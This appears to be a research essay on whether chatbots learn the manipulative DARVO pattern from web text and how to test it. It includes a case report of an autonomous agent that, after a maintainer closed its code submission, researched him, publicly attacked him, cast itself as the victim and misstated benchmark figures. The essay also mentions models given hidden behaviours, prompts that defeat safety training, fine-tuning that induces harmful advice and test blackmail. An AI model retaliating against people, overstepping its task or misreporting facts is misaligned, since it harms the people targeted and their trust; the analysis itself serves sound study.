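# Do large language models reproduce manipulative rhetoric learned from online discourse, and how can it be tested?

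## The rhetorical tactics and how a language model is trained

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it collected from the web. The web contains many arguments, in forum threads and comment sections, in which people deny a fault, attack whoever pointed it out and claim to be the victim. Chatbots built on these models have occasionally replied in the same way. The models may have learned this pattern from the web text, or it may come from later training, instructions or the conversation itself. Most of the evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a count of how often the full pattern occurs in model outputs.

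In an invented example of the pattern, a user asks a chatbot how many days lie between 3 March and 3 April, and it answers 30. The user points out that March has 31 days, so the answer should be 31. The chatbot replies that it never gave a wrong figure, that the user worded the question carelessly and is now twisting its words, and that such scolding is unfair after all its efforts to help. Claiming that it never gave a wrong figure is a denial. Blaming the user's wording is an attack, specifically a counter-accusation, because it answers a complaint by accusing the person who made it. Calling the scolding unfair is a role reversal, because it presents the chatbot as the injured party and the user as the wrongdoer.

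### Deny, attack, reverse

Psychologists call this sequence DARVO, short for "deny, attack, reverse victim and offender". Jennifer Freyd, the psychologist who introduced the term in 1997, describes it in *What is DARVO?* as a reaction that wrongdoers, particularly sexual offenders, may show when held accountable. They deny the behaviour, attack the person confronting them, and present themselves as the victim and the accuser as the offender. She writes that two common forms of denial are "it didn't happen" and "it wasn't harmful", and that institutions can also use DARVO, as when police charge a rape victim with lying.

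Freyd's central example is an "actually guilty" person who poses as the falsely accused. Denial is a fault only when the accusation is true. If the chatbot had answered 31 and the user had insisted on 30, the chatbot would have been right to stand by its answer. Giving way would have been sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Insults and self-pity would still have been bad manners, but the exchange would not have been DARVO in Freyd's sense. So nobody can score a transcript for DARVO without knowing who was right. The style of a denial is not enough to establish guilt. Freyd hypothesises that guilty people are more likely than innocent ones to respond this way, but she adds that the hypothesis needs more research.

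Freyd based the concept on her own observation and analysis, and researchers have since built a questionnaire to measure it. The first version had 72 statements, 18 for each of the three moves and 18 for apologies. People who had confronted someone rated how closely each statement resembled the response they got. Durland, Harsey and Freyd (2025), in *Assessing Perpetrator Responses to Confrontation*, give "Whatever you're saying happened isn't my fault" as an example of denial, "You're a liar" of attack, and "I'm the real victim here" of reversal. They tested the list on 319 people from an online panel and 261 students, then cut it to 18 items. Most of the confrontations were domestic and ordinary. In the online panel, about a third concerned conflict with a romantic partner, about a fifth concerned disrespect from a friend or relative, and 8% concerned physical attacks. The items describe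 only wording, so they are a convenient starting point for labeling a chatbot's replies.

The evidence on whether the tactic works on people comes mainly from experiments in which students read short fictional accounts. *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies* (Harsey and Freyd, 2023) used a story in which a student, Emily, accuses Professor Smith of groping her in his office. The sample was 235 undergraduates according to the method section and 230 according to the abstract. Everyone read the same statement from Emily, then one of four randomly assigned versions of the professor's side. In two versions he used DARVO, saying that he never touched her, that she had been flirting for a better grade, and that one false accusation might end his career. One of these two also included an apology of the "sorry if I made her uncomfortable" type. The third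 version had that apology without the DARVO, and in the fourth the professor declined to comment.

Of the students who read DARVO, 60.7% thought the professor deserved punishment, compared with 82.3% of the others. Twelve students in the DARVO group (nearly 10%) thought Emily should face punishment, compared with one in the other group, and another 23% of the DARVO group were unsure. The ratings of character and blame shifted less. DARVO explained only about 2% of the variation in how responsible the students held the professor, a small effect by the study's own classification, and it made no detectable difference to how responsible they held Emily.

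In an earlier study by the same pair, *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)* (Harsey and Freyd, 2020), 316 students read a story of violence between dating partners. As in the later study, DARVO made the victim less believable and the perpetrator seem less abusive, but here it also made the perpetrator less believable. The later paper suggests that the type of violence may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the 2020 story told readers that the attack had happened and had caused visible bruises, so a denial contradicted what they already knew. If so, the result bears on chatbots, because a user who has just caught a chatbot's arithmetic mistake would also know that a denial was false. In a second experiment with 360 students, those forewarned by a description of DARVO found the perpetrator less believable and the victim more believable.

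Neither study compares DARVO with a plain, civil denial, so some of the measured effect may come from denial alone, or from hearing a second side of the story. In the 2020 study, the perpetrator in the comparison version accepted responsibility and expressed remorse. In the 2023 study, half of the comparison group heard nothing from the professor, and the other half read an apology that admitted nothing. The readers were also bystanders, whereas in a private chat the person on the receiving end is usually the only reader.

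### Form, effect and intent

Someone who calls a chatbot's reply manipulative may be making any of three claims. The claim about form is that the reply contains the rhetorical moves and responds to a justified complaint. The claim about effect is that the reply leads a reader to doubt a true complaint, drop it, or blame themselves. The claim about intent is that the system produced the reply in order to have that effect. People easily shift from one claim to another, partly because the word "tactic" implies a purpose.

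A manipulative tactic does not influence every reader, even when the speaker is human. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, ran five experiments with 2,941 participants on one element of DARVO, the word "victim". Participants read invented news reports that applied the label to the accuser, the accused or neither. In the first experiment, about an alleged assault at a student party, support for the accused man was 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the report used no label and 2.77 when it called him a victim of false allegations. Whether he or a friend applied the label made no reliable difference. Across the experiments, however, the effect was robust only among participants who later cited the victim language as an influence. In the first experiment, they made up 36.5% of those who saw a label. In another experiment, with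 accuser and accused of the same sex, the label did not raise support for the accused (2.68 with it, 2.69 without). A transcript in which a chatbot claims injury can therefore show that it used the tactic, but showing that the tactic had an effect requires measuring readers' responses.

Intent is even harder to establish. Freyd's definition concerns people who have something to lose, and observers infer their motive from the situation. A language model that has learned how quarrels usually go could write every line of the invented reply above without pursuing any goal, so the wording cannot establish intent. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from showing that the model makes counter-accusations when they would spare it some penalty and stops when they would not. Form is much easier to check than the other two claims because it requires only a transcript and an answer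 key.

### From web text to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage offers a different place for a habit to enter.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then compares this guess with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the right token would have got a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training pushes down is

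$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The training loss measures how accurately the model predicts what people wrote, regardless of whether they behaved well. Suppose that in a certain kind of thread, the accused person responds by attacking the accuser 30% of the time. The model then minimizes its loss by giving such a reply a probability of 0.3.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. From the first lines of a recipe it produces the rest, and from the first lines of a flame war it tends to produce more flame war. It has no settled role as an assistant. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents the training of the OLMo 2 family of models in detail, reports that the first stage, pretraining, used mostly web text and took 90 to 95% of the computation that went into the base models. For the smallest model described there,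 pretraining supplied 3.90 of 4.05 trillion tokens.

The remainder is mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as an intermediate stage in which developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve skills such as mathematics and reasoning. In OLMo 2, that mixture included 17 billion tokens of instruction data, which consists of tasks paired with model answers. A base model of this sort has already seen requests followed by helpful answers, so it is slightly inaccurate for researchers to treat its behaviour as a pure sample of what models learn from the web.

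Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with example conversations in which people or other models write good replies to a range of requests. The model learns to predict those replies just as it learned to predict web pages. Training with rewards comes next. The model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grades may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates human raters, or from an automatic check such as running a piece of code. Developers may strengthen a behaviour deliberately at this stage, or by accident because it happens to score well. If a chatbot blames its users, the cause could therefore be the web text, either part of post-training, or something in the prompt.

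### How much quarrelling the training text contains

The idea that models learn DARVO from online discourse assumes that their training text contains plenty of such discourse. Open corpora allow a partial check. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) presents a corpus of 3,059 billion tokens and lists its sources. Reddit, the only social-media source listed, supplied 89 billion tokens, or 2.9%. Its share of documents is larger, at 377 million out of 4,367 million (close to 9%), because comments are short. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 81% of the tokens.

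The 2.9% is a minimum for forum text, since the crawled pages also include forums and comment sections. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that sorts a cleaned portion of Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. One format combines discussion forums with comment sections, because the model that did the first labelling could not reliably tell them apart. Question-and-answer forums are a separate format. This kind of classifier is well suited to measuring how much conversation a corpus contains, but its topic and format labels don't show how the people in a thread treat one another.

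Filters also affect what text reaches the model, and they were not designed with rhetoric in mind. For the web part of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues kept only pages that scored as English and removed text that many pages repeat, such as menus and headers. They also dropped paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, which probably removes a larger share of casual comments than of edited prose. Then they trained two classifiers on a collection of toxic comments, one to detect hate and one to detect sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold. Such a filter should catch slurs, but it is much less likely to catch "I never said that, you're twisting my words, and frankly I'm the one who deserves an apology". No sentence or clause in that reply is hateful, but the way it responds to a justified complaint is offensive, and a classifier that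 scores each sentence separately cannot detect that.

Quality filters change the mix of training data in less visible ways. Wettig and colleagues found that a widely used filter for educational value favours roughly the same kinds of page as a mixture tuned for an exam-style test of knowledge. That mixture raises the share of academic writing and question-and-answer forums. A developer who selects for educational value may therefore include more question-and-answer pages without intending to.

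DARVO is a reply to a complaint and is recognisable only alongside it, so the way forum text is prepared for training matters. When Soldaini and colleagues compared ways of preparing Reddit data, treating each comment as a separate document worked best. Text in this form includes many angry comments but seldom shows what provoked them, though pages crawled from other forums can still contain whole threads. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later project from the same institute, moved further from raw conversation. In its mid-training mixture, 5.9% of 100 billion tokens came from "Reddit To Flashcards", a set of synthetic questions and answers. The material may originate in forum conversations, but the flashcard format leaves little room for grievances. Counting every token labelled "Reddit" would therefore overstate how much arguing is in these models' training data.

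All these figures are for open projects, and the developers of closed models do not publish theirs. Soldaini and colleagues observed in 2024 that GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude came with little or no information about their training data, not even its size, and that the developers of the strongest openly downloadable models of the time had not released their data either. Outsiders can therefore only guess how much forum text went into the commercial chatbots that most people use, and how developers filtered it.

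The figure DARVO researchers cite most for how often people behave this way comes from a survey of 138 undergraduates who had confronted someone over a wrongdoing. Nearly 72% said that the other person had used phrases representing all three moves (Harsey, Adams-Clark and Freyd, 2024, *Associations between defensive victim-blaming responses (DARVO), rape myth acceptance, and sexual harassment*). If that is even roughly right, the full sequence is a normal human response to a complaint. But the figure is a poor guide to how common the sequence is in web text. The students were recalling confrontations in their own lives, and they judged for themselves that a wrong had occurred. The survey also counts confrontations, whereas a study of web text would need to count comments, most of which don't respond to an accusation. Studies of personal attacks online would be more relevant, but an attack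 is only one of the three moves, and many attacks aren't responses to anything.

If one in a thousand of the Reddit documents in Dolma were a reply of this kind, a rate chosen only for illustration, the corpus would contain about 377,000 of them. That would be a tiny fraction of the corpus, but far more examples than anyone will read in a lifetime. Only experiments on the training data can show whether that many examples are enough to shape what a chatbot does after post-training.

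## Theory: four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose the chatbot in the invented date example really did deny its mistake, blame the user and complain of unfair treatment. The cause might be imitation, with the model reproducing a pattern it learned from arguments in its pretraining text. The behaviour might instead be a reward side effect, meaning that nobody intended it but replies of this kind happened to score well during post-training. The designers might have deliberately trained the model to behave this way. Or the cause might lie in the conversation, where an operator's instructions or a user's hostility prompted behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

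### Rewards, designers and prompts

Carroll, Chan and colleagues considered two of these explanations in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), before most of the relevant experiments existed. They called imitation of internet data the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model. A model can learn it from novels and other pretraining texts, and a suitable prompt can then bring it out. But they expected a significant portion of manipulative behaviour to come from training incentives. They define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward or lowers its loss during training. For example, they suggest that chatbots may sound authoritative when they are wrong because confident wording persuades the people who grade the answers.

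That mechanism explains denial better than it explains the rest of DARVO. A firm denial can earn a good grade from a rater who does not know the right answer. An attack on the user is harder to explain this way, because raters usually judge a reply from the user's side and would presumably mark down an insult. Rewards for approval seem more likely to produce sycophancy, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that its own 2023 analysis points to human feedback as a contributor. Other rewards might favour attacks. If a company rewarded a chatbot for keeping people in conversation, a quarrel could score better than a quick apology, which gives the user a reason to leave. Only reward experiments can show whether this happens.

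Developers can deliberately train a model to manipulate. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) discusses Cicero, a Meta system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and combines a language model with reward-based training to produce strategic and adversarial rhetoric. Safety researchers also implant bad behaviour on purpose, as in Anthropic's AuditBench (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing detection methods. But companies have no obvious motive to train a general-purpose chatbot this way, since few would gain from insulting their customers. More plausibly, they might train a chatbot to stand by correct answers under pressure and find that it also stands by wrong ones, which would be a side effect rather than deliberate training.

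Prompts can have large effects without further training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models with prompts that told them to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the questions. If an operator tells a chatbot never to admit a mistake and to blame the user, instruction-following is enough to explain a reply that does so. But a user's insult doesn't describe how to respond, so a model that counter-attacks must already have learned to associate insults with counter-attacks. A hostile context can therefore only be part of the explanation.

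### From predicting text to playing a speaker

Imitation rarely requires a model to copy a particular comment. A more general account of the process is several years old, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, gives a current version.

The account begins with next-token prediction. When a forum thread reaches the line "You deleted my post, didn't you?", the next words depend heavily on who is answering. A contrite moderator will reply differently from a combative one, and the earlier comments contain clues about which kind this is. Using those clues improves the model's predictions, so pretraining pushes the model to learn kinds of speakers as well as vocabulary and facts. A persona is any kind of speaker that the model can imitate and that a context can call up.

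A base model can respond to an accusation in many ways, and the preceding text determines how much weight each one gets. Post-training shifts the weights. *The persona selection model*, a formal statement of this view posted to a discussion forum, treats each training conversation as evidence about the assistant's character. Training on a reply raises the weight of characters who would give it and lowers the weight of those who would not. After training on many courteous replies, a courteous assistant has most of the weight, but other characters keep some, and the conversation can still increase it. The post uses this to explain why a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can defeat safety training. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

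By the same reasoning, hostile questioning could be evidence that the person being questioned fights back, because many threads with hostile questioning continue that way. This is an inference from the account and needs its own test.

Lu and colleagues found signs of a range of personas inside three models by recording their internal activity as they answered questions in 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, and "narcissist" was among the least similar in two of the three models. When the researchers shifted the internal activity of two base models towards the assistant end of this range, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often than before. Much of the assistant persona therefore seems to come from helpful people in the pretraining text.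 The experiments did not test whether the same text also supplies a persona that uses DARVO.

### The mixture formula

The persona account implies that the probability of a tactic is an average over personas, weighted by how strongly the context calls up each one:

$$P(\text{tactic} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{personas}} P(\text{persona} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{tactic} \mid \text{persona}).$$

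In an invented example with only two personas, a defensive arguer uses the tactic 40% of the time and the assistant persona uses it 0.5% of the time. In an ordinary conversation the arguer has a weight of 2%, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 1.3%. If hostile questioning raises the arguer's weight to 30%, the rate becomes 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.005, or about 12.4%. The tactic is now more than nine times as common, even though each persona still uses it at the same rate.

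For the weight to rise that far, the odds of arguer to assistant must go from 2:98 to 30:70, a 21-fold increase. By Bayes' rule, the hostile questioning would have to be 21 times as likely in a conversation with a defensive arguer as in one with an assistant. That ratio may be realistic for forum threads, where a polite apology often ends the dispute, but it is less realistic for a chatbot whose post-training included plenty of angry users and calm replies.

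A different cause can produce the same figure. Suppose the arguer's weight stays at 2%, but a side effect of the reward has raised the assistant persona's own rate to 11.8%. The overall rate is again about 12.4%, but this time it is the same in polite and hostile conversations. A researcher who examined only hostile conversations could not tell which cause was responsible.

The formula gives each persona a fixed rate, which is too simple. *R$^2$A* (2026) sets out a more general version in which behaviour also depends on context. Experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggest that context is important. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary advice conversations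 about situations the stories had not covered. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the simulated user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 0.3% of conversations with a rude user.

Stories about fictional people thus changed how the assistant itself responded to insults, while leaving it helpful the rest of the time. This is quite different from DARVO, because the characters in the stories stayed friendly while giving bad advice. Further training on a small set of stories written for the purpose is also far more concentrated than exposure to a few quarrels scattered through trillions of tokens.

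A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* tested which characters have the most influence. The researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories that gave different characters different odd habits. For example, when told not to do something, helpful characters might start talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers added instructions that made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. The model had evidently learned both habits, and the context determined which one appeared, much as the mixture formula implies.

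If pretraining works similarly, obvious trolls may have less influence on a chatbot than their numbers suggest. Knowledgeable and generally helpful posters who become defensive when corrected could have more, because they resemble the assistant. Technical forums probably contain a fair number of them.

*A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, a forum post, proposes that AI systems, like people, can form a picture of themselves from their past behaviour and from reflection. It criticises the view that this process is a matter of narrowing down a fixed set of personalities. If this is right, a chatbot that has already denied a mistake might keep denying it to stay consistent, whatever personas it learned from the web. Lu and colleagues found that how assistant-like a reply was depended more on the user's latest message than on how assistant-like the previous reply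 had been, which is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind in current models.

### How the explanations combine

A model may learn a persona in pretraining, and rewards may then make that persona appear more often. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router view", in which post-training develops a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. If training rewarded user engagement, the mechanism could learn to select whichever persona kept a given user talking, even if no persona aimed for engagement. That might be a flatterer for some users and someone argumentative for others. The model would have learned its combative lines from web text, but it would use them so often because of the reward.

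Post-training can also strengthen a persona indirectly. Models trained to write insecure code can become hostile in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious or sarcastic character would insert such flaws, so the training makes the model more likely to adopt such characters in other contexts too. A similar process might produce denial, even if nobody rewarded DARVO itself. If an automatic check rewarded a model for passing off unfinished work as complete, training might favour a character who covers up mistakes, and such a character might also lie about them when confronted.

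A chatbot might therefore learn counter-accusations from forums, retain them because no grader penalised them, and use them only when a user is insulting. Removing any one of these conditions might prevent the behaviour. It then makes more sense to measure how much the rate of counter-accusations changes when researchers alter each condition than to ask which one is the real cause.

### The main objection to imitation

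Developers design post-training largely to suppress speakers like the defensive arguer. Its example conversations show a patient assistant, and graders penalise rudeness. Models also learn to apologise from web text, such as customer-service replies and forum posts like "you're right, I've corrected it". Since the assistant resembles these courteous people more than a troll, their influence should be stronger. Imitation could explain an apology as easily as a counter-attack, so it explains little until someone specifies which contexts should produce which response.

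Defenders of the imitation explanation can reply that post-training may not cover unfamiliar settings. Where it gave no clear guidance, a model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned from pretraining text. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), part of its investigation into models that resorted to blackmail in tests, also examines how far safety training carries over to new situations. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, their models stayed near that persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was.

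Some of their example messages are close to complaints. One, from a group that kept models in the assistant persona, tells the model that a draft is too "buzzwordy". Another, from a group that caused drift, accuses the model of "still hedging" and performing a routine. Both users find fault, but the second questions the model's sincerity. A plain correction about the number of days in March may therefore be a poor way to elicit DARVO, and an accusation of bad faith may work better. Drift alone would not be enough, however. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful replies. To elicit DARVO, a quarrel would have to move the model towards a defensive speaker in particular.

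This reply keeps the imitation explanation but narrows what it predicts. Users often correct chatbots, and post-training probably includes many such exchanges. Imitation should then produce little DARVO after ordinary corrections and more in long, personal or otherwise unusual disputes. If researchers found DARVO mainly after ordinary corrections, they would have reason to suspect that post-training causes it.

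### What would separate the explanations

Such predictions should be stated before the results are known. In the discussion under *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that much of the evidence for the account would have seemed just as favourable if it had come out the other way. For example, the account could also have explained a model that learned to write insecure code and remained friendly, since most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. A co-author of the post disagreed, replying that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate. The commenter's general point, that evidence is stronger when it confirms a surprising prediction made in advance, also applies to DARVO. Almost any angry reply from a chatbot resembles something on the web, so resemblance alone is weak evidence.

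*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that, if post-training selects and refines a persona that already exists, the base model should contain all its "ingredients". So if a chatbot uses DARVO by imitation, its base model should also produce it when continuing a quarrel. But a base model trained on web text can continue almost any quarrel, so finding DARVO there would not rule out the other explanations. The change in the rate of DARVO between training stages is more informative.

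Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on another behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a water supply. It continued the text with the outcome leading to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, so the preference must have arisen after pretraining.

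Another approach is to change the pretraining text and keep the post-training the same. Researchers could remove quarrels from the text, or add or repeat them so that they form a larger share of it. If the finished chatbot's behaviour changed accordingly, that would be good evidence that the text matters. Rewards could still play a role, because reward training can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, and a model trained without quarrels might not produce any manipulative replies to strengthen. To test the role of rewards, researchers would also need to change them while keeping the text fixed.

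The simplest way to test the roles of instructions and hostile context is to use neutral prompts, in which the user politely makes a justified complaint and nothing tells the model how to respond. The table gives the predictions for each explanation acting alone.

| Explanation | Base model | Later training stages | Changed corpus, same post-training | Changed rewards, same corpus | Neutral prompt |
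|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Uses the tactic about as often as people do in similar threads | Rate falls, but less in settings that post-training did not cover | Rate rises with more quarrels and falls with fewer | Little change, unless the new rewards suppress the persona | Low rate, which rises as the conversation comes to resemble a quarrel |
| Reward side effect | No more often than people do in similar threads | Rate rises during reward training | Little change, as long as the model sometimes produces the tactic | Rate falls when the tactic no longer earns reward | Tactic appears if the situation resembles one in which it earned reward |
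| Deliberate training | No more often than people do in similar threads | Rate rises at the stage where designers train for it | Little change | Rate falls if designers used rewards to train it and then remove them | Tactic appears wherever the designers intended it |
| Instructions or hostile context | Tactic appears when the preceding text calls for it | Rate stays low unless the prompt calls for the tactic | Little change if instructions describe the tactic, more if only hostility prompts it | Little change, unless the new rewards teach the model to resist such prompts | Tactic disappears or becomes very rare |

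## Case reports: systems that denied, accused or claimed injury

Much of what the public knows about combative chatbots comes from people who published their exchanges with them. Their prompts were seldom neutral, and nobody varied the conditions to find a cause. The reports do show how the behaviour looks outside a laboratory, and sometimes which instructions the system was following. The most thoroughly documented case involves an agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act without a person approving each step.

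### The quarrel over matplotlib

On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that gives a model a personality file and lets it work largely unsupervised. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the opening of the submission, which proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent where safe.

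Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the submission. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the incident, that the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. The task was also a training exercise for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, measured it and written it up, which took him longer than making the change would have.

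The agent responded within about 40 minutes, according to the timeline in Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*. It published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its own blog, then linked to it in a comment under the closed submission. The comment ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted by Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*). A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the dispute as a battle and listed the agent's steps under headings such as "Counterattack". Later on 11 February, the agent published an apology.

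Shambaugh told his side the next day, and the story spread widely. The agent went on submitting code to other projects. Its operator, the person who had set it up, left it running for six days after the attack and eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously.

### Attack and role reversal, but little to deny

In the passages that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent attacked him by claiming that he "lashed out" because AI threatened his sense of his own value, and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched his record of contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him elsewhere online. The agent also reversed the roles of victim and offender by presenting itself as the victim of discrimination, although it had submitted code that the project's rules did not allow.

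Denial is harder to identify in the first post because nobody had accused the agent of much. Shambaugh had only pointed out that the task was meant for human contributors, and the agent never claimed to be human. The post insisted that the code was not wrong or bad, but Shambaugh had not said it was. Freyd's definition starts with someone being held accountable for a wrong. The first post is closer to a grievance about a refusal, though it also attacks Shambaugh and presents the agent as the victim.

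People later held the agent accountable for the post itself, and this time it apologised, which is roughly the opposite of DARVO. However, Shambaugh noted that the attack stayed online after the apology. In a later comment about who was to blame, the agent argued that it could "only operate within the parameters I was given", which shifts some of the responsibility elsewhere. But the agent accepted in the same comment that the behaviour had occurred, and Shambaugh found the comment too confused to deserve much weight.

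The agent also misrepresented the facts in a way that made its grievance look stronger. In *Two Hours of War*, it accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy by contrasting his earlier work with its own: "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". But the 36% came from benchmarks that Shambaugh himself had run, which the agent's original submission credited to the project's description of the task. The post also left out a second case from those benchmarks, in which the gain was only 24%. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

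Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is an informal impression from the target of the attack, and some of the commenters may have been bots. Still, readers who saw only the agent's version were plausibly more likely to believe it. Their position was similar to that of the students who read a professor's denial in Harsey and Freyd's experiment, although those students had also read the accuser's statement.

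*Two Hours of War* lists commands for looking up Shambaugh's history under the words "Research the target", and one of its lessons is "Research is weaponizable". The commands are better evidence of intent than the commentary. If they are genuine, the agent collected material about Shambaugh before writing about him, which takes more than continuing an angry paragraph. The commentary was written for a blog that the operator had told the agent to keep, and a model can produce a dramatic account of its own actions as easily as of anyone else's. The post also included a plan to monitor Shambaugh's reaction and possibly appeal to the other maintainers, but the apology came later the same day, which suggests the plan was not very stable.

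### What the agent's instructions contained

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. The operator gave a copy to Shambaugh, who published it in full. The file opens by describing the agent as important and as "a scientific programming God!" A section headed "Don't stand down" continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." The file also includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech.

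The file also contains restraints. It recommends "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" begins with an instruction not to be an asshole. It does not mention retaliation, researching opponents or publishing attacks. A commentator whom Shambaugh quotes called it "a very tame configuration", and Shambaugh stresses that it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

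"Don't stand down" is nevertheless close to an instruction for the first two moves of DARVO. It assumes that the agent is right and describes opposition as bullying. Once an agent following it classifies a refusal as intimidation, the agent has a reason to fight back and has already cast itself as the injured party. On the persona account, such a file would also lead the model to act like a proud, combative speaker, including in ways the file doesn't list.

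The operator said they supervised the agent very little from day to day. They had told it to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its submissions, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed they responded to the first complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest a "not" is missing.

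It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" or the free-speech line had appeared. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others resemble model prose. The operator also reported that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If the agent edited its own file after reading other agents' posts, it could have picked up a combative attitude from online discourse after training. Testing this would require the file's full revision history.

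### Autonomous, directed or faked

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file and the possibility that the agent's own edits made the file combative. He thought a mix of the two was most likely, with the operator supplying several lines and the agent changing others.

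Shambaugh's best evidence that the agent acted autonomously is its pattern of activity. He analysed the public record and found that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. The agent wrote two posts of around 1,000 words each, with research and invented details, faster than he thought a person could. Their style also differed markedly from that of the operator's statement, which had spelling errors and rambled more.

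This pattern of activity makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an operator giving orders, since a single message such as "write a post about this guy" would leave the same pattern. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have sent messages at any time, that the only available logs are of the agent's public actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and that the published personality file might be invented. The operator also had a clear interest in minimising their role. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but added that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

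Others were more doubtful. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called Rathbun "the alleged AI agent" and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook clearly came from humans pretending to be bots. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that such humans produced 54% of the activity there. That figure does not transfer directly to this case, because posting on a social network as a fake bot takes much less work than keeping up 59 hours of regular programming activity. A month after the attack, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) still said that an agent had "allegedly" produced the post.

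The odds are the judgement of one person, who was the target. They also concern who was in control, not where the rhetoric came from. Even if the operator ordered an attack, its form might have come from the model's training text. If the agent acted alone, its personality file might still have prompted most of what it did.

### Where the rhetoric could have come from

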